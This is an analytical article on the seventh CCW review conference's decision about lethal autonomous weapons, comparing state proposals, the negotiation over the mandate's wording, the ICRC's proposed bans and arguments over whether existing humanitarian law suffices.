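Review conferences take place about every five years. At the seventh, in Geneva, states with very different proposals had to decide what the experts should do next. The table compares those proposals with the outcome, using figures from 日本時事新聞.

| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
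| **Seven states seeking a treaty** | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| **Compromise proposal from Peru's ambassador** | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| **Adopted decision** | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven countries were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating a protocol instead of discussing them all again first.

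In its November 4 paper, the United States argued that governments could apply a non-binding document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that autonomy, when used well, can reduce danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

Russia took the hardest line. It argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons and raised procedural objections, Jurist reported. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and the final document does not name the states responsible.

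Supporters of a treaty were in the majority. On October 29, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, gave a lower count midway through the conference in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two figures measure different things, because a state can vote for talks without promising to support a binding result.

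In the CCW, however, one objection can block a decision. Løvold, who favours a treaty, tracked the changes in wording. A clear majority had backed Peru's proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference had been removed.

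Løvold's account depends partly on what delegates said after closed meetings, but it is consistent with the adopted text. The final document instructs the experts to write, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument should specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states can carry them out. The experts must also consider whether the law needs further development. They will meet from March 1 to 5 and from August 30 to September 3, 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. Their report to the 2028 meeting of CCW members is supposed to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

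Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The new mandate asks for a complete text, whereas the earlier one asked only for elements. But the step is small, because a state that opposes binding rules can block the recommendation in the expert group or block the protocol when all the members meet. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

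Even a binding protocol would cover only some abuse, because the CCW applies to wars between states and civil wars but not to riots and other internal disturbances. The CCW would not cover a government that used autonomous drones on protesters, though human rights law would still apply.

### What the ICRC would prohibit

The ICRC wants a treaty with two bans, one of which would cover autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. This might include a munition that keeps learning after launch, or one whose model nobody has tested where the army plans to use it. According to the ICRC, this ban had wide support in the expert group but was not in the final text.

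The second ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on whether they have raised a hand or dropped a rifle, and the ICRC doubts that using a sensor to match people to a profile is a reliable way to identify lawful targets. It also objects on ethical grounds to leaving a decision to kill to a machine.

All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The treaty would limit the duration, area and scale of each use, and a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

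The ban on unpredictable weapons and most of the restrictions would mainly prevent misuse. The ban on targeting people would do more to prevent abuse, because armies that obeyed it would not own weapons that a commander could send to hunt people on a list. But it would not affect a system like Lavender as long as officers approved each name. The ban might also help against malicious use, since militias could not steal such weapons from armies that obeyed it, but a militia could still build one from civilian parts.

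### Is existing law enough?

Defenders of existing law point out that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon. If Russian forces knew that the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia served only civilians, the strike was unlawful whether a pilot or a program steered the drone. The main obstacle to justice in such cases is that nobody can arrest the people responsible, and a treaty would not change that unless it created a police force.

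They also argue that a ban drafted now could outlaw future weapons that would spare civilians. Suppose enemy soldiers hold a trench in an empty field. Under the ICRC's proposal, an army could not use a munition that recognises soldiers and attacks only them, but it could still shell the whole trench. The shells might kill a medic whom a better munition would have avoided. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban on targeting people, but it assumes that the munition can recognise a medic or a surrendering soldier, which nobody has publicly demonstrated.

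A protocol also binds only the states that join it. Of the 128 CCW members, 111 had joined the protocol on blinding lasers by May 2026. States adopted that ban in 1995, before anyone had used such lasers in war, so armies gave up little by accepting it. Autonomous drones are already in use, and several of the states that voted against the October resolution make or use them.

The best argument for a treaty is that existing rules leave too much to the attacker's judgement. Humanitarian law requires an army to take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" harm, but it sets no limit on how large an area a munition may search and no standard for how reliable its model must be. Each state decides these questions for itself, usually in secret, so two states could review the same weapon in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

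Specific rules would also be easier to enforce, because they would depend less on proving what someone was thinking. In the Zaporizhzhia case, a rule limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature might let prosecutors rely on the target types in the drone's code instead of proving what the attackers believed. A propane tank, for instance, is not military by nature. Russia would almost certainly not have joined the treaty, but the rule would still help investigators, journalists and courts in states that had joined.

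Treaties can also influence states that stay outside them. The United States never joined the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, yet the American company Textron stopped making the CBU-105 cluster bomb in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. Defenders of existing law could use the same case, since the bomb was designed to leave fewer unexploded submunitions than older models. The treaty's influence also has limits, as the United States sent older cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023.

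The argument from existing law is convincing for deliberate abuse, which is already a crime and continues because governments protect the people who commit it. It is much weaker for misuse, because an army that wants to obey the law cannot learn from general principles how much testing the law demands or how small a search area must be. Non-binding guidance could supply some of those details sooner than a treaty, as the American paper argues, but a government could abandon it as soon as it became inconvenient in a war.

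States that want a treaty could leave the CCW process and negotiate without the objectors, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then write stronger rules by majority vote, but Russia and the United States probably would not join. Countries that do join can also leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would withdraw from the landmine treaty, citing the danger from Russia, which had never joined.
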